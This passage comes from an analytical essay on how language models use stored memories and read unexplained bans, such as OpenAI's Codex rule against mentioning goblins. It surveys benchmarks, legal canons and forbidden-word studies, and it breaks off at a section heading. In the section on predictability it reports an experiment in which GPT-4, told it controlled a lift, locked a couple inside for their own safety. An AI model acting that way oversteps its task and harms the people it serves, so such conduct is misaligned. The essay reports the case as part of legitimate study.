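GPT-4o brought up few irrelevant facts, but it also failed to use useful memories in more than half of the control cases. Claude Opus 4.5 brought up slightly more irrelevant facts but hardly ever missed a relevant one, so its judgement was much better. Across all 18 models, how often a model brought up irrelevant facts was only weakly related to how often it missed relevant ones.

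Pulipaka and colleagues also tested how stable these results are by rewording 50 of the questions. The failure rate for irrelevant memories went from 36% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they replaced the ChatGPT-style system prompt with a Claude-style one, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 38% to 50%, but the rates for other models changed less or fell. Phrasing doesn't seem to change the overall rate by much, but it could still change individual verdicts, since new errors and corrected ones cancel out in an average. Reasoning had no consistent effect. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 used fewer irrelevant memories than the ordinary version (49.5% against 61.5%), while the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B used more (91% against 76%).

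Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, asked models directly to judge relevance, rather than inferring the judgement from their answers as these tests do. They showed a model one preference and one request, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. For instance, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for audio to fall asleep to. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%.

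These scores are very poor, especially as the prompt told the models to judge whether each preference applied. The format may make the models look worse than they are, because a model that would only mention the preference in passing might choose "support" as a compromise. Feng and colleagues also concluded that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results from four models don't establish this, since the smallest model had the lowest score.

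### Telling a model to be selective

Feng and colleagues found that telling models to use only relevant memories did not fix their overuse of memories. On the researchers' own test cases, the reminder made almost no difference, with models handling 40.0% of preferences correctly without it and 39.5% with it. On a set of real failures from a commercial assistant, the share fell from 54.8% to 24.1% with the reminder.

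*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) got a very different result. The study gave models the profiles of ten invented users, with preferences such as a humorous tone, emojis or the nickname "Rambo", and asked for formal messages to recipients such as a tax agent or a court clerk. Some preferences, such as bold text, suited the message, and others plainly did not. The standard prompt only told the model to consider the user's memories. The selective version added two sentences telling it to include only preferences "appropriate for the given task" and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms.

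| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, standard prompt | Selective prompt | Suitable preferences applied, standard prompt | Selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

These results are about as good as a prompt instruction can produce. Gemini 3 Pro stopped making most of its mistakes, and its proper use fell by less than four points. Every model lost at least a little proper use. The count of remaining errors may be slightly too high, since the automated judge disagreed with a human on 11% of a sample.

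The instruction probably worked so well because the cases were easy. Yoon and colleagues kept only cases on which three annotators agreed, and hardly anyone would, for example, sign a letter to a court clerk as Rambo. Their wording also told the models to judge by the norms of the task, whereas a reminder to judge applicability doesn't tell them how.

The same study gives the best evidence on how reasoning interacts with such a rule. Under the standard prompt, reasoning made models apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. Under the selective prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B applied fewer unsuitable preferences and more suitable ones than the version without reasoning. The written reasoning suggests why. In typical failures, the model treated the preferences as a checklist to complete, while in successful cases it considered whether each one suited the recipient. Reasoning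 seems to help when the prompt makes relevance something to reason about, as an "unless relevant" clause does.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a stricter prompt that told models to ignore all memories by default, to use one only when "strictly necessary to answer correctly", and to leave it out when uncertain. Models used fewer irrelevant memories, but they also neglected useful ones. A prompt produced by automatic optimisation balanced the two better. It distinguished between memories that are directly relevant, those that should only affect the tone, and those to ignore, and it gave an example of good and bad use. However, most of the improvement was in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so wording that works for one model may do little for another.

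The same researchers also tried removing memories before the model saw them, using a program that measured how similar each memory was to the question. As they raised the required similarity from zero to 0.6, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to none, but failures to use relevant ones rose from 20% to 97%. Similarity is a crude measure of relevance, and a threshold of 0.6 blocked nearly everything. Both rates changed less when a separate language model chose the memories. Failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use relevant ones rose from 19% to 27%.

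All these benchmarks rely on researchers' or annotators' views of what is relevant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead had 87 users compare two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with their own memories and one without. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers.

| Instruction about memories | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
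|---|---|---|---|
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |

People liked the answers with memories more as the instruction became stricter, but even with the strictest one, they preferred them only slightly more often than answers without memories. The researchers had picked questions where memories changed the answer substantially, so the results include few harmless uses of memories. People were also inconsistent about when a personal fact improves an answer, so no model will match their judgments every time. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

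### From memories to banned subjects

These experiments test whether a model uses a piece of information, whereas OpenAI's rule restricts what the model mentions. A model can do either without the other. For example, an assistant can recommend vegetarian restaurants without saying that it remembers the user's diet. Ignoring a memory usually makes an answer less suitable for the user, while avoiding a word may only make it clumsier.

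The unwanted behaviour also has a different cause. A model overuses memories because they are in its context, often with a note telling it to consider them, whereas GPT-5.5 learned its goblin habit in training. The rates of irrelevant memory use therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model will bring up a goblin. Memories also come as a list, with about ten items per case in *PersistBench*, which a model can go through before it writes. The phrase "other animals or creatures" doesn't come with a list, so the model has to notice each candidate as it comes up.

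The trade-off between the two errors probably does carry over. When researchers made models or filters more selective, they usually lost some proper uses along with the improper ones. The loss was small when the cases were clear and the wording moderate, and large when the threshold was very strict. A question about how long pigeons live is at least as clear as a letter to a court clerk, and a model should rarely get it wrong. The balcony that needs a net is a much harder case, and the Codex wording, "absolutely and unambiguously", is closer to "strictly necessary" than to "appropriate for the given task". Models can therefore plausibly tell when a target is relevant in obvious cases, but it is doubtful that they can in the rest. For bans on a subject, this conclusion is an inference from similar tasks.

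### Claude Code's wrapper around CLAUDE.md

Anthropic's Claude Code has used a relevance gate on a much larger scale, for the instructions that users write in a file called CLAUDE.md, the counterpart of AGENTS.md in Codex. In *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, a post on HumanLayer's website, Kyle (2025) suggested putting a logging program between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers to record everything the agent sends. In the log, the contents of CLAUDE.md appear inside a user message, with a system reminder that the material "may or may not be relevant" and that Claude should not respond to it "unless it is highly relevant to your task".

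Kyle says this is why Claude often ignores CLAUDE.md. The more material the file contains that doesn't apply to every task, the more likely Claude is to ignore its instructions, including the useful ones. Kyle guessed that Anthropic added the reminder because many users fill the file with narrow fixes for past annoyances, and that Claude Code gave better results when it ignored those fixes.

The evidence for the reminder's wording is solid, since anyone could repeat the observation. The claim about its effect is much weaker, because the post offers no controlled test and Claude might ignore instructions for other reasons. Kyle estimated that Claude Code's system prompt contains about 50 instructions, and argued that models follow all their instructions less well as the number grows. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends keeping the file under 200 lines because longer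 files reduce adherence, and warns that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance" in any case. A proper test would run the same tasks with the same file, once with the reminder and once without it. This would not be hard, because the logging program could remove the reminder.

It is unclear whether Claude Code still adds the reminder. Anthropic's documentation confirms that the contents of CLAUDE.md arrive as a user message after the system prompt, but doesn't mention any text around them.

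The reminder is also vague. Telling Claude not to "respond to" the file could mean that it shouldn't comment on the file, which would be sensible because a user who asks for a bug fix probably doesn't want comments on their style guide. It could also mean that Claude shouldn't follow the file. The relevance condition also seems to apply to the file as a whole, although only some lines may matter to the task.

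This would be particularly awkward for a user who put a rule against mentioning goblins in CLAUDE.md. The user means the rule for tasks that have nothing to do with goblins, such as fixing a payroll database. But on the second reading of the reminder, Claude could dismiss the rule as irrelevant during those tasks and pay most attention to it when the user was writing a game about goblins, where the ban does the most harm.

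For some instructions, Claude Code can match file names instead of relying on Claude to judge relevance. A user can attach a rule to a file pattern, and Anthropic explains that the program then loads the rule only when Claude reads a matching file. For example, a rule about a programming interface can load when Claude opens a file in the interface's folder. This works for rules that apply to particular files, but not for a ban on irrelevant mentions of pigeons, which isn't tied to any file or folder.

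## How far the ban reaches

The argument that a rule like the Codex one is harmless also assumes that the rule applies only to what it was meant to cover. OpenAI meant to stop GPT-5.5 from calling software faults goblins, but it wrote a ban on "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", which a model could reasonably interpret in three ways.

- Literal: the ban covers every animal and every imaginary creature, including dairy cows.
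- By kind: it covers the six named creatures and others like them, such as imps, but not dairy cows.
- By purpose: it covers creature words used as a verbal tic, whichever creature they name.

Suppose a user asks Codex to explain inheritance, the way one class of objects in a program takes on the features of another. Textbooks often use an `Animal` class with `Dog` and `Cat` beneath it. Under the literal reading, the model needs a different example, such as vehicles, because no animal is unambiguously relevant to inheritance. The other two readings allow the dogs and cats. But reading the rule by its purpose isn't always more lenient. The purpose counts against calling every tangled function "a kraken", because that is the same habit with a new creature, even if krakens are a different kind of thing from pigeons.

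OpenAI's own account supports reading the ban by its purpose. OpenAI wrote that its changes to the training of later models made goblins less likely to "over-appear or show up in inappropriate contexts", which is a complaint about a manner of writing. But the Codex sentence gives no reason for the ban, so a model has to guess the purpose from the list of six creatures and the surrounding prompt.

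### What ogres and pigeons have in common

Courts interpret lists that end in a general phrase using rules of thumb, or canons, one of which is *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"). Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, define it as the rule that the general words cover only things similar in nature to the specific ones. The idea is at least as old as Roman law. Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, cites a bequest of "wine in amphorae Aminaean and Greek and all sweet things". The jurist Labeo thought that "sweet things" meant only drinks, because the wine came first.

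The usual justification is that the list would otherwise be pointless. If OpenAI had meant every animal, it could have left out the pigeons.

To apply the canon, a reader looks for a category that covers all the listed items. "Imaginary creatures" leaves out raccoons and pigeons, and "wild animals" leaves out the other four. A category that combines the two is just "animals or creatures" again, so the canon does not narrow the literal reading. "Whimsical creatures" may be closer to what OpenAI had in mind, but it is vague and arguably fits a frog better than an ogre.

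The category "troublemakers" fits the six words better. Gremlins break machines, raccoons raid bins, pigeons foul ledges, and trolls and ogres eat people. A ban on troublemakers would extend to rats and imps but not to dolphins or frogs, which happens to match OpenAI's finding that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The category also suits the model's habit of using these words, since a troublemaker is a natural metaphor for a software fault. But it is a guess made after the fact, and a model could easily settle on a different category. The actual link between the six words is that OpenAI found them overused in GPT-5.5's training data, and nobody could infer that from the words themselves.

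The argument that a broad reading makes the listed names pointless is also weaker for prompts than for statutes. Prompt writers repeat themselves for emphasis, and the Codex prompt contains the whole goblin sentence twice. OpenAI may have listed the creatures the model mentioned most, then added the catch-all to keep it from switching to others.

Ordinary readers follow the canon only some of the time, even when the listed items are obviously of one kind. Tobia and colleagues asked Americans about a law that refers to "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages". Of those asked, 70% thought it covered only alcoholic drinks, while the rest thought it included drinks such as orange juice. When the same words appeared outside a law, 62% limited them to alcohol, which was not significantly different from chance.

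Chen tested a list whose items fit more than one category. More than 1,500 American adults considered whether a price or tax increase on "trays, glasses, dishes, or other tableware" applied to paper napkins. In the tax version, 39% of those told to use the ordinary meaning of the words said yes, compared with 51% of those who also read an explanation of the canon. The canon arguably should have lowered that share, because trays, glasses and dishes are reusable and paper napkins aren't. But people also put napkins on the table for a meal, so the canon can support either answer. The effect may be partly noise, since 48% of people given no guidance said yes, and the canon made no detectable difference in the price version. Still, the result suggests that telling a model to apply *ejusdem generis* would not settle what else belongs in a list with ogres and pigeons.

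### Bugs, zombies and ducks

Programmers use animal and creature words all the time, so this ban is awkward for a coding agent. The rule can stop a model from calling a bug a goblin only if "talk about" covers any use of a word, but a literal ban that broad would also forbid the word "bug".

A literal ban on the words would cover every term in the table below, unless the term was relevant. The table shows whether the other two readings would also cover each term, taking "troublemakers" as the kind.

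| Term | Meaning | By kind | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | A fault in a program | Covered | Allowed |
| Worm | A program that copies itself from one computer to another | Covered | Allowed |
| Zombie process | A process that has finished but stays in the system's list because its parent hasn't collected its exit status | Covered | Allowed |
| Daemon | A program that runs in the background | Covered | Allowed |
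| Duck typing | Accepting any object that has the required methods, whatever its class | Not covered | Allowed |
| Canary release | Giving a new version to a few users first, to see whether it fails | Not covered | Allowed |
| Rubber-duck debugging | Finding a fault by explaining the code to a toy duck | Not covered | Allowed as serious advice |
| Python | A programming language | Doubtful | Allowed |
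| The Linux penguin | The mascot of the Linux operating system | Not covered | Allowed if the user asks about it |

The reading by kind works poorly here because it allows the toy duck, which an answer rarely needs, and forbids "bug" and "daemon", which programmers use every day. Only the purposive reading distinguishes technical terms from decorative ones.

The relevance condition helps when the user has already used the term. A question about Python makes the word "Python" clearly relevant, even though the snake is not. Cases where the agent has to introduce the term are harder. A user might ask why finished processes still appear in a list. The agent could correctly call them "defunct processes", but the user would find it harder to look up the problem without the more common name, "zombie processes". "Gradual rollout" is a looser substitute for "canary release", because it leaves out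 the idea of watching a small group for failures before going further. "Duck typing" has no good everyday synonym.

Even the six listed names have technical uses. OGRE is a 3D graphics engine, and the Raccoon attack is a way of breaking some encrypted connections. A moderation tool may need to detect trolls. If a user asks why two inputs to a hash function can produce the same output, the standard explanation is the pigeonhole principle. When there are more inputs than possible outputs, at least two inputs must share an output. The user didn't mention pigeons, and the word is on the list, so only the relevance exception or the purpose of the rule would permit the term.

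GPT-5.5 almost certainly doesn't avoid all these words. If Codex had stopped using the word "bug", its users would have noticed within hours. The literal reading is more likely to cause harm when a substitute is available and the loss is hard to notice, as with the zombie process or the `Animal` class.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should treat instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, when instructions conflict, a model should give priority to "the letter and spirit" of those with higher authority. The phrase doesn't settle what a model should do when the letter and the spirit of a single instruction conflict.

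*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review dated 3 November, describes a later revision that adds an extended discussion of letter and spirit. In it, OpenAI tells the model to consider other evidence of what the person giving an instruction wants and, if a request is ambiguous, to cover the possible meanings where it can. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in the cases their authors "did not fully anticipate", but it also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The same approach applies to instructions from developers.

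Some of this other evidence is in the Codex prompt, where the goblin sentence is near a rule against using "seam" and "cut" as filler. This suggests that OpenAI was worried about tics, so a model following the revised Spec would lean towards interpreting the ban by its purpose. An answer can't satisfy both readings, because it must either mention a pigeon or leave it out. The revised Spec appeared about six months after GPT-5.5, so it can't have shaped how that model first interpreted the rule.

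Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, deals more directly with unexplained restrictions. The January 2026 version tells Claude to follow an odd-looking restriction from an operator (a business that builds on Claude) if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. The more harmful an instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Anthropic compares Claude to a new employee. A new customer service employee at an airline who was told not to discuss the weather would probably guess that the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow the instruction.

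The goblin rule easily passes this test, since not wanting silly metaphors in a professional tool is a good reason. Knowing how far to take an unexplained rule is much harder than knowing whether to obey it, because the answer depends on a guess about the reason. An employee who thinks the airline is worried about delays will refuse to discuss a storm at the destination, but may still tell a customer which suitcase is waterproof. Similarly, a model that guesses the reason is to avoid silly metaphors will still use the term "zombie process". If it guesses that OpenAI is in a trademark dispute over the word "goblin", it will avoid the word everywhere, including in file names.

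### Wording against purpose in experiments

The most relevant experiments on how models apply rules come from Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, whose August 2026 version covers 13 models. They adapted a method that researchers had used on people, with short stories in which someone may or may not have broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. The four versions of the story have close counterparts in Codex:

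| Restaurant visitor | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose | Counterpart in a Codex answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly pet dog | Yes | Yes | "There's a little goblin in your config file" |
| A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No | "This is a zombie process" |
| A man with a naughty pet monkey | No | Yes | "This function is a cursed toaster" |
| Colleagues having dinner | No | No | "There's an error in your config file" |

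The first study compared 115 people with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. Some read published stories and others read new ones that could not have been in the models' training data. Both the wording and the purpose affected people's and every model's judgments. People and models relied slightly less on the wording in the new stories, although the researchers had tried to match the two sets exactly. This shared change makes it unlikely that the models were only repeating published results.

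The wording usually mattered more than the purpose. In a second study with smaller, newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, breaking the wording had an estimated effect of 1.75 to 2.72 points on a seven-point scale, while defeating the purpose had an estimated effect of 0.8 to 1.19 points. The models' average ratings closely tracked people's, with a median correlation of 0.91. These results held when the researchers changed the system prompt and reversed the scale.

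Individual models differed a great deal in how literally they read a rule, so the same ban could reach considerably further in one model than in another. In a yes-or-no version, half the prompts told the model to answer within four seconds and half told it to reflect for fifteen, though neither changed how long it computed. When someone had broken only the rule's wording, Claude 3 Opus judged the rule broken in 89% of cases with the four-second prompt and 98% with the fifteen-second prompt. When someone had defeated only the rule's purpose, the figures were 18% and 24%. Gemini was much less literal, at 54% and 70% for the wording and 46% and 49% for the purpose.

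Nunes and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model for which OpenAI wrote the goblin rule. Its judgments depended on both a rule's wording and its purpose, and did not change detectably between low, medium and high reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wording less weight as its reasoning effort increased, whereas people become more literal when they have to wait before answering. In a small sample of the models' written reasoning, few passages mentioned a rule's purpose, even when someone had defeated the purpose without breaking the wording.

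These results suggest that GPT-5.5 can apply a rule by its purpose, but the stories made this easy by stating the purpose, which the Codex sentence doesn't do. The models were also judging someone else's behaviour, whereas a coding agent applies the rule to its own words as it writes. No story had a catch-all or a gate, so the results show how models weigh wording against purpose but not what they would count as "other animals or creatures".

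People extend a ban even when nobody tells them its purpose. Tobia and colleagues described a rule that no one may enter restaurants with dogs or cats, and asked about a man with a pet rabbit. About half the respondents thought the ban also covered some other animals when the rule was a law, and 64% thought so in an everyday setting. The rule had no catch-all phrase, so the respondents who extended it must have supplied their own reason.

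In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution into rules without a stated purpose and had five open models judge whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied. Each model judged the same answers with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and with an instruction to read it broadly. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, the model's unguided verdict showed which reading it favored by default. All five models favored the broad reading on average. Their default verdicts also often matched a strategy based on the canon that general terms have their general meaning, which is roughly the opposite of *ejusdem generis*.

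However, most models read some of the rules narrowly, including one against harming or offending non-Western traditions. The rules were also vague, such as one requiring an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". A ban on goblins is more like a ban on dogs than like these rules, so the restaurant results deserve more weight. Both studies still suggest that the ban would reach further than OpenAI intended. A model that stresses the wording would read "animals" in the catch-all as covering all animals, and so would a model that gives general terms their general meaning.

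Two studies that tested models as judges also found that they followed formal law closely. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal based on a real war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant was and how strongly precedent applied. The model decided more like law students than like judges, who had followed precedent less and sympathy more. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every case. These results are only weak evidence about how models interpret a ban on mentioning goblins, because a model that ignores sympathy for a defendant may still consider the purpose of a rule.

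Models also seem able to predict how people would read a disputed phrase. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) collected 180 real disputes in which a judge had relied on one canon over another, and asked thousands of lawyers and non-lawyers for their readings. The leading AI models' predictions matched the majority reading about as well as the judges' decisions did. A model that reads the goblin rule too widely may therefore be able to predict quite well how people would read it. But the majority reading is not necessarily what the author meant, and many people might well read "other animals or creatures" literally.

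### Predictability and absurd results

Literal reading is attractive mainly because it is predictable. A developer can work out what a literal model will do by reading the prompt, without guessing what the model will think the prompt is for. This matters because models can interpret the same rule differently. For 20 of the 56 rules that He and colleagues tested, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation usually reduced disagreement. Several methods worked, not only literal reading, and the best one depended on the rule.

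Reading the rule literally also gives a model less room to make excuses. A model that applies the goblin rule by purpose has to judge whether its own goblin is a tic, which it is badly placed to do. OpenAI conceded that a single "little goblin" can be charming, and a model could decide that each of its goblins is charming. The problem gets worse as the stakes rise. He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was controlling a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple who didn't know about a virus lockdown asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier review, Mowshowitz accepted that models have to follow the spirit of their instructions to work well, but worried about where this leads in much more capable systems.

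The argument for reading a rule by its purpose is that its writer can't foresee every case. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) gives the example of an appeal filed a day late because the lawyer was in hospital. A formalistic judge would dismiss it because the statute has no exception, while another judge would consider what the deadline is for. Many legal systems accept some version of this reasoning. Under the absurdity doctrine in American law, for instance, a court can disregard or modify a provision if applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse. A coding agent's refusal to say "daemon" because of a rule about goblins would probably be such a result.

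Whether a model should read a rule by its wording or its purpose depends mostly on how much harm a mistake could do. The Codex prompt also forbids destructive git commands unless the user clearly requests them. A model should follow that rule's wording closely, because a wrong guess about its purpose could lose the user a week's work. A wrong guess about the purpose of the goblin rule produces a silly metaphor, so reading by purpose is clearly better there. But both rules are in the same prompt and use the word "never", so the model has to infer that it should treat them differently.

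## Why a model may say the forbidden word anyway

A model can read the ban too widely and leave out useful words, but it can also write "goblin" when the prompt forbids it. The simplest explanation for this second failure is that the instruction was too weak to overcome the model's tendency to use the word. A more worrying one is that the instruction introduces the word, making the model say it more often than it would with no instruction. If that usually happened, OpenAI's rule would be making the problem worse, since it names six creatures twice in every session that uses the prompt.

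### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how a ban on a word competes with a model's tendency to use it. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious one-word answer. The prompts were split evenly among idioms (such as "Spill the ___", for "beans"), facts, common sense, creative prompts and surreal sentences. Each prompt had two versions, one that only asked for a one-word answer and one that also banned the expected word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in total, and used a program to check them for the forbidden word.

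Rana calls the inclination semantic pressure, or P0. It is the probability that the model gives the word X when nothing forbids it. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "Paris", "paris" and "Paris." can be different token sequences. The definition therefore adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that spell the word:

P0 = Σ P(s₁ | prompt) · P(s₂ | prompt, s₁) · …, summed over every sequence s that spells X.

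A P0 of 0.9 means that the model would give the word about nine times in ten without the ban.

With the ban, the model still gave the forbidden word in 9% of answers at low pressure (a P0 below 0.2) and 46% at high pressure (0.8 or above). Rana fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(−2.40 + 2.27·P0), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the probability of a violation, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For P0 = 0.5, the sum in brackets is −1.265, which gives a violation rate of about 22%. This is close to the observed rate of 20% for prompts with a P0 between 0.4 and 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the observed rate was 21%, compared with about 31% on the curve. Only 391 of the 2,500 prompts had a P0 between 0.2 and 0.8, so the prompts with a P0 nearer 0 or 1 largely determine the curve's shape.

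On average the ban worked, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why Negative Constraints Backfire". It reduced the use of words in the middle band from about half the time to 20%. At the top of the scale, it roughly halved the use of words that the model would almost always have given without it.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern when models write code. They followed more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual way of coding, but did 9.3 percentage points worse on constraints that went against it. GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins was also learned in training, so a ban on goblins should be harder for it to follow than a ban on a word it rarely uses.

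### Why the curve can't be extended to goblins

The curve never reaches zero, so it gives a violation rate of about 8% even at P0 = 0, where the model would never have used the word anyway. That figure is an artefact of the curve, so it isn't evidence that forbidding such a word makes it appear. Rana fitted the curve to prompts for which the forbidden word was a natural answer, and "goblin" is not a natural answer to a question about a payroll database.

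Applying the 8% to each place in a long answer where the word could go would be even worse. With 100 such places, the chance of at least one "goblin" would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and no coding agent uses the word that often.

The general relationship probably carries over, so a model should break the rule more often where the word would otherwise be more likely. In a coding answer, that likelihood is close to zero in most sentences but could be high once the model has written "there's a little" about a faulty configuration file. A model writing at length can avoid the problem by starting the sentence differently, which isn't possible in a one-word answer.

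But a coding agent also has many more opportunities to break the rule. Suppose each message still has a 1% chance of mentioning a goblin under the rule, and an agent sends 40 messages a day. The chance of at least one mention that day is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The user would see a goblin roughly every third day and might conclude that the model ignores the rule, although it complies in 99% of its messages.

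### Inside the model

Rana used a technique called the logit lens to see when the forbidden word emerges in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The technique applies the model's final output step to its internal state at an earlier layer, which gives a provisional prediction. The word's probability stayed near zero through most of the layers, whether or not the model eventually said the word. The probabilities in the two cases diverged only in layers 21 to 27.

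At the final layer, the ban lowered the word's probability from 30% to 8% when the model avoided the word, but only from 71% to 66% when it said the word anyway. The word was therefore much more likely in the failures even before the ban was added.

Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text, offers little evidence that failures happen because the model picks up the forbidden word but misses the "do not". Among high-pressure prompts, the forbidden word received 20.5% of the attention within the instruction in failures and 20.0% in successes, while the words "do not" received 14.1% and 14.2%.

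Rana then copied the internal state at one layer from the run without the ban into the run with it. This is activation patching, the same kind of copying that showed where a small model tests an "if" condition. Copying states from layers 24 to 27 raised the word's probability by up to 7 percentage points, so these late states do contribute to the model's tendency to say the word.

Copying states from the earlier layers lowered the word's probability by as much as 22 points. This is odd, because a state from a run without the ban should, if anything, make the word more likely. The prompt with the ban is longer, so the copied state may not have suited the new context. Patching supports the view that the last layers matter, but it doesn't explain why the same instruction works for one prompt and not another.

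### Whether naming the word backfires

Rana attributes 87.5% of failures to priming, in which mentioning a word makes it more likely to come up, and concludes that naming the forbidden word is the main risk. But the paper counts a failure as priming whenever the forbidden word received more attention than "do not", even if the ban had made the word less likely. In the paper's averages for high-pressure prompts, the word also received more attention than "do not" when the ban worked, and since the pattern is just as common in those cases, it can't explain the failures.

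A better test is whether the ban raised the word's probability. On average, the ban lowered it, even in the failures, so the main problem seems to be that the ban was too weak. An average can hide prompts where the ban made the word more likely, and priming may explain some of the failures. But even a rise in probability would not prove that naming the word caused it, because Rana compared only prompts with and without the ban, and adding any sentence can shift the probabilities a little. A third prompt that banned an unrelated word would have measured that shift.

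### The white bear

The idea that a ban can backfire comes from psychology. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear. They thought of it anyway, and when later allowed to think of it, they did so more than people who had never had to suppress the thought. Psychologists call this ironic rebound. Wegner proposed that suppressing a thought requires a process that keeps checking for it, and that the checking keeps the thought active. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) applies this explanation to language models that have seen an answer and must write out reasoning without revealing it. The paper argues that a model has to represent the answer in order to avoid it, and that this affects everything the model writes.

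Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for rebound in nine open models. They built 5,000 prompts that introduced a topic, banned a word and then continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt asked for something about farm animals, banned "sheep" and went on to mention cows and pigs. The researchers then measured the probability that the next word would be the banned one. They reported rebound in eight of the models, strongest when the added text was related to the topic. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, showed little or none.

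However, Mann and colleagues' main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after the longest stretches of added text. A difference of 3 bits means that the word was 2³, or eight times, as likely soon after the ban. This could happen even if the ban didn't backfire, because a recently mentioned word is often more likely to recur. An instruction to mention sheep might well produce the same decline with distance. To show that the ban backfires, they would have to compare the results with those from a prompt that doesn't contain it. They also measured only probabilities and did not have the models write answers, so the results don't show how often a user would see the word.

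Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts with and without the ban and found no rebound in what the model wrote. They gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks such as describing an arctic environment, where the concept was a white bear. The concept came up in 10.0% of answers when the prompt gave no instruction about it, in 12.3% when the prompt banned something else, and in none when the prompt banned the concept itself. However, they also write that they excluded answers containing the concept from their analyses of the ban. If they did so before counting, the last figure would be zero regardless of what the model wrote.

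Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the model's internal state. The concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, harder when the prompt banned it, and much harder when the prompt never mentioned it. A model told to avoid white bears therefore represents them internally, as it presumably must to follow the instruction. In true ironic rebound, the concept would be easiest to detect under the ban, and they acknowledge that they did not consistently find this. Answers written under the ban were only slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers to prompts that left it out, by 0.012 on the similarity measure.

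More advanced models may be better at keeping such a representation out of their output. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Most of them represented the word more strongly than a random one even when told not to think about it, though less strongly than when told to. In the older Claude 3 models, this representation was still present in the final layer, which feeds directly into the choice of the next word, but in Claude Opus 4.1 it had faded by that layer. The sentence was fixed, so the models had no opportunity to say the word, but the result illustrates how a concept can be active inside a model without affecting what it writes.

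### Newer and larger models

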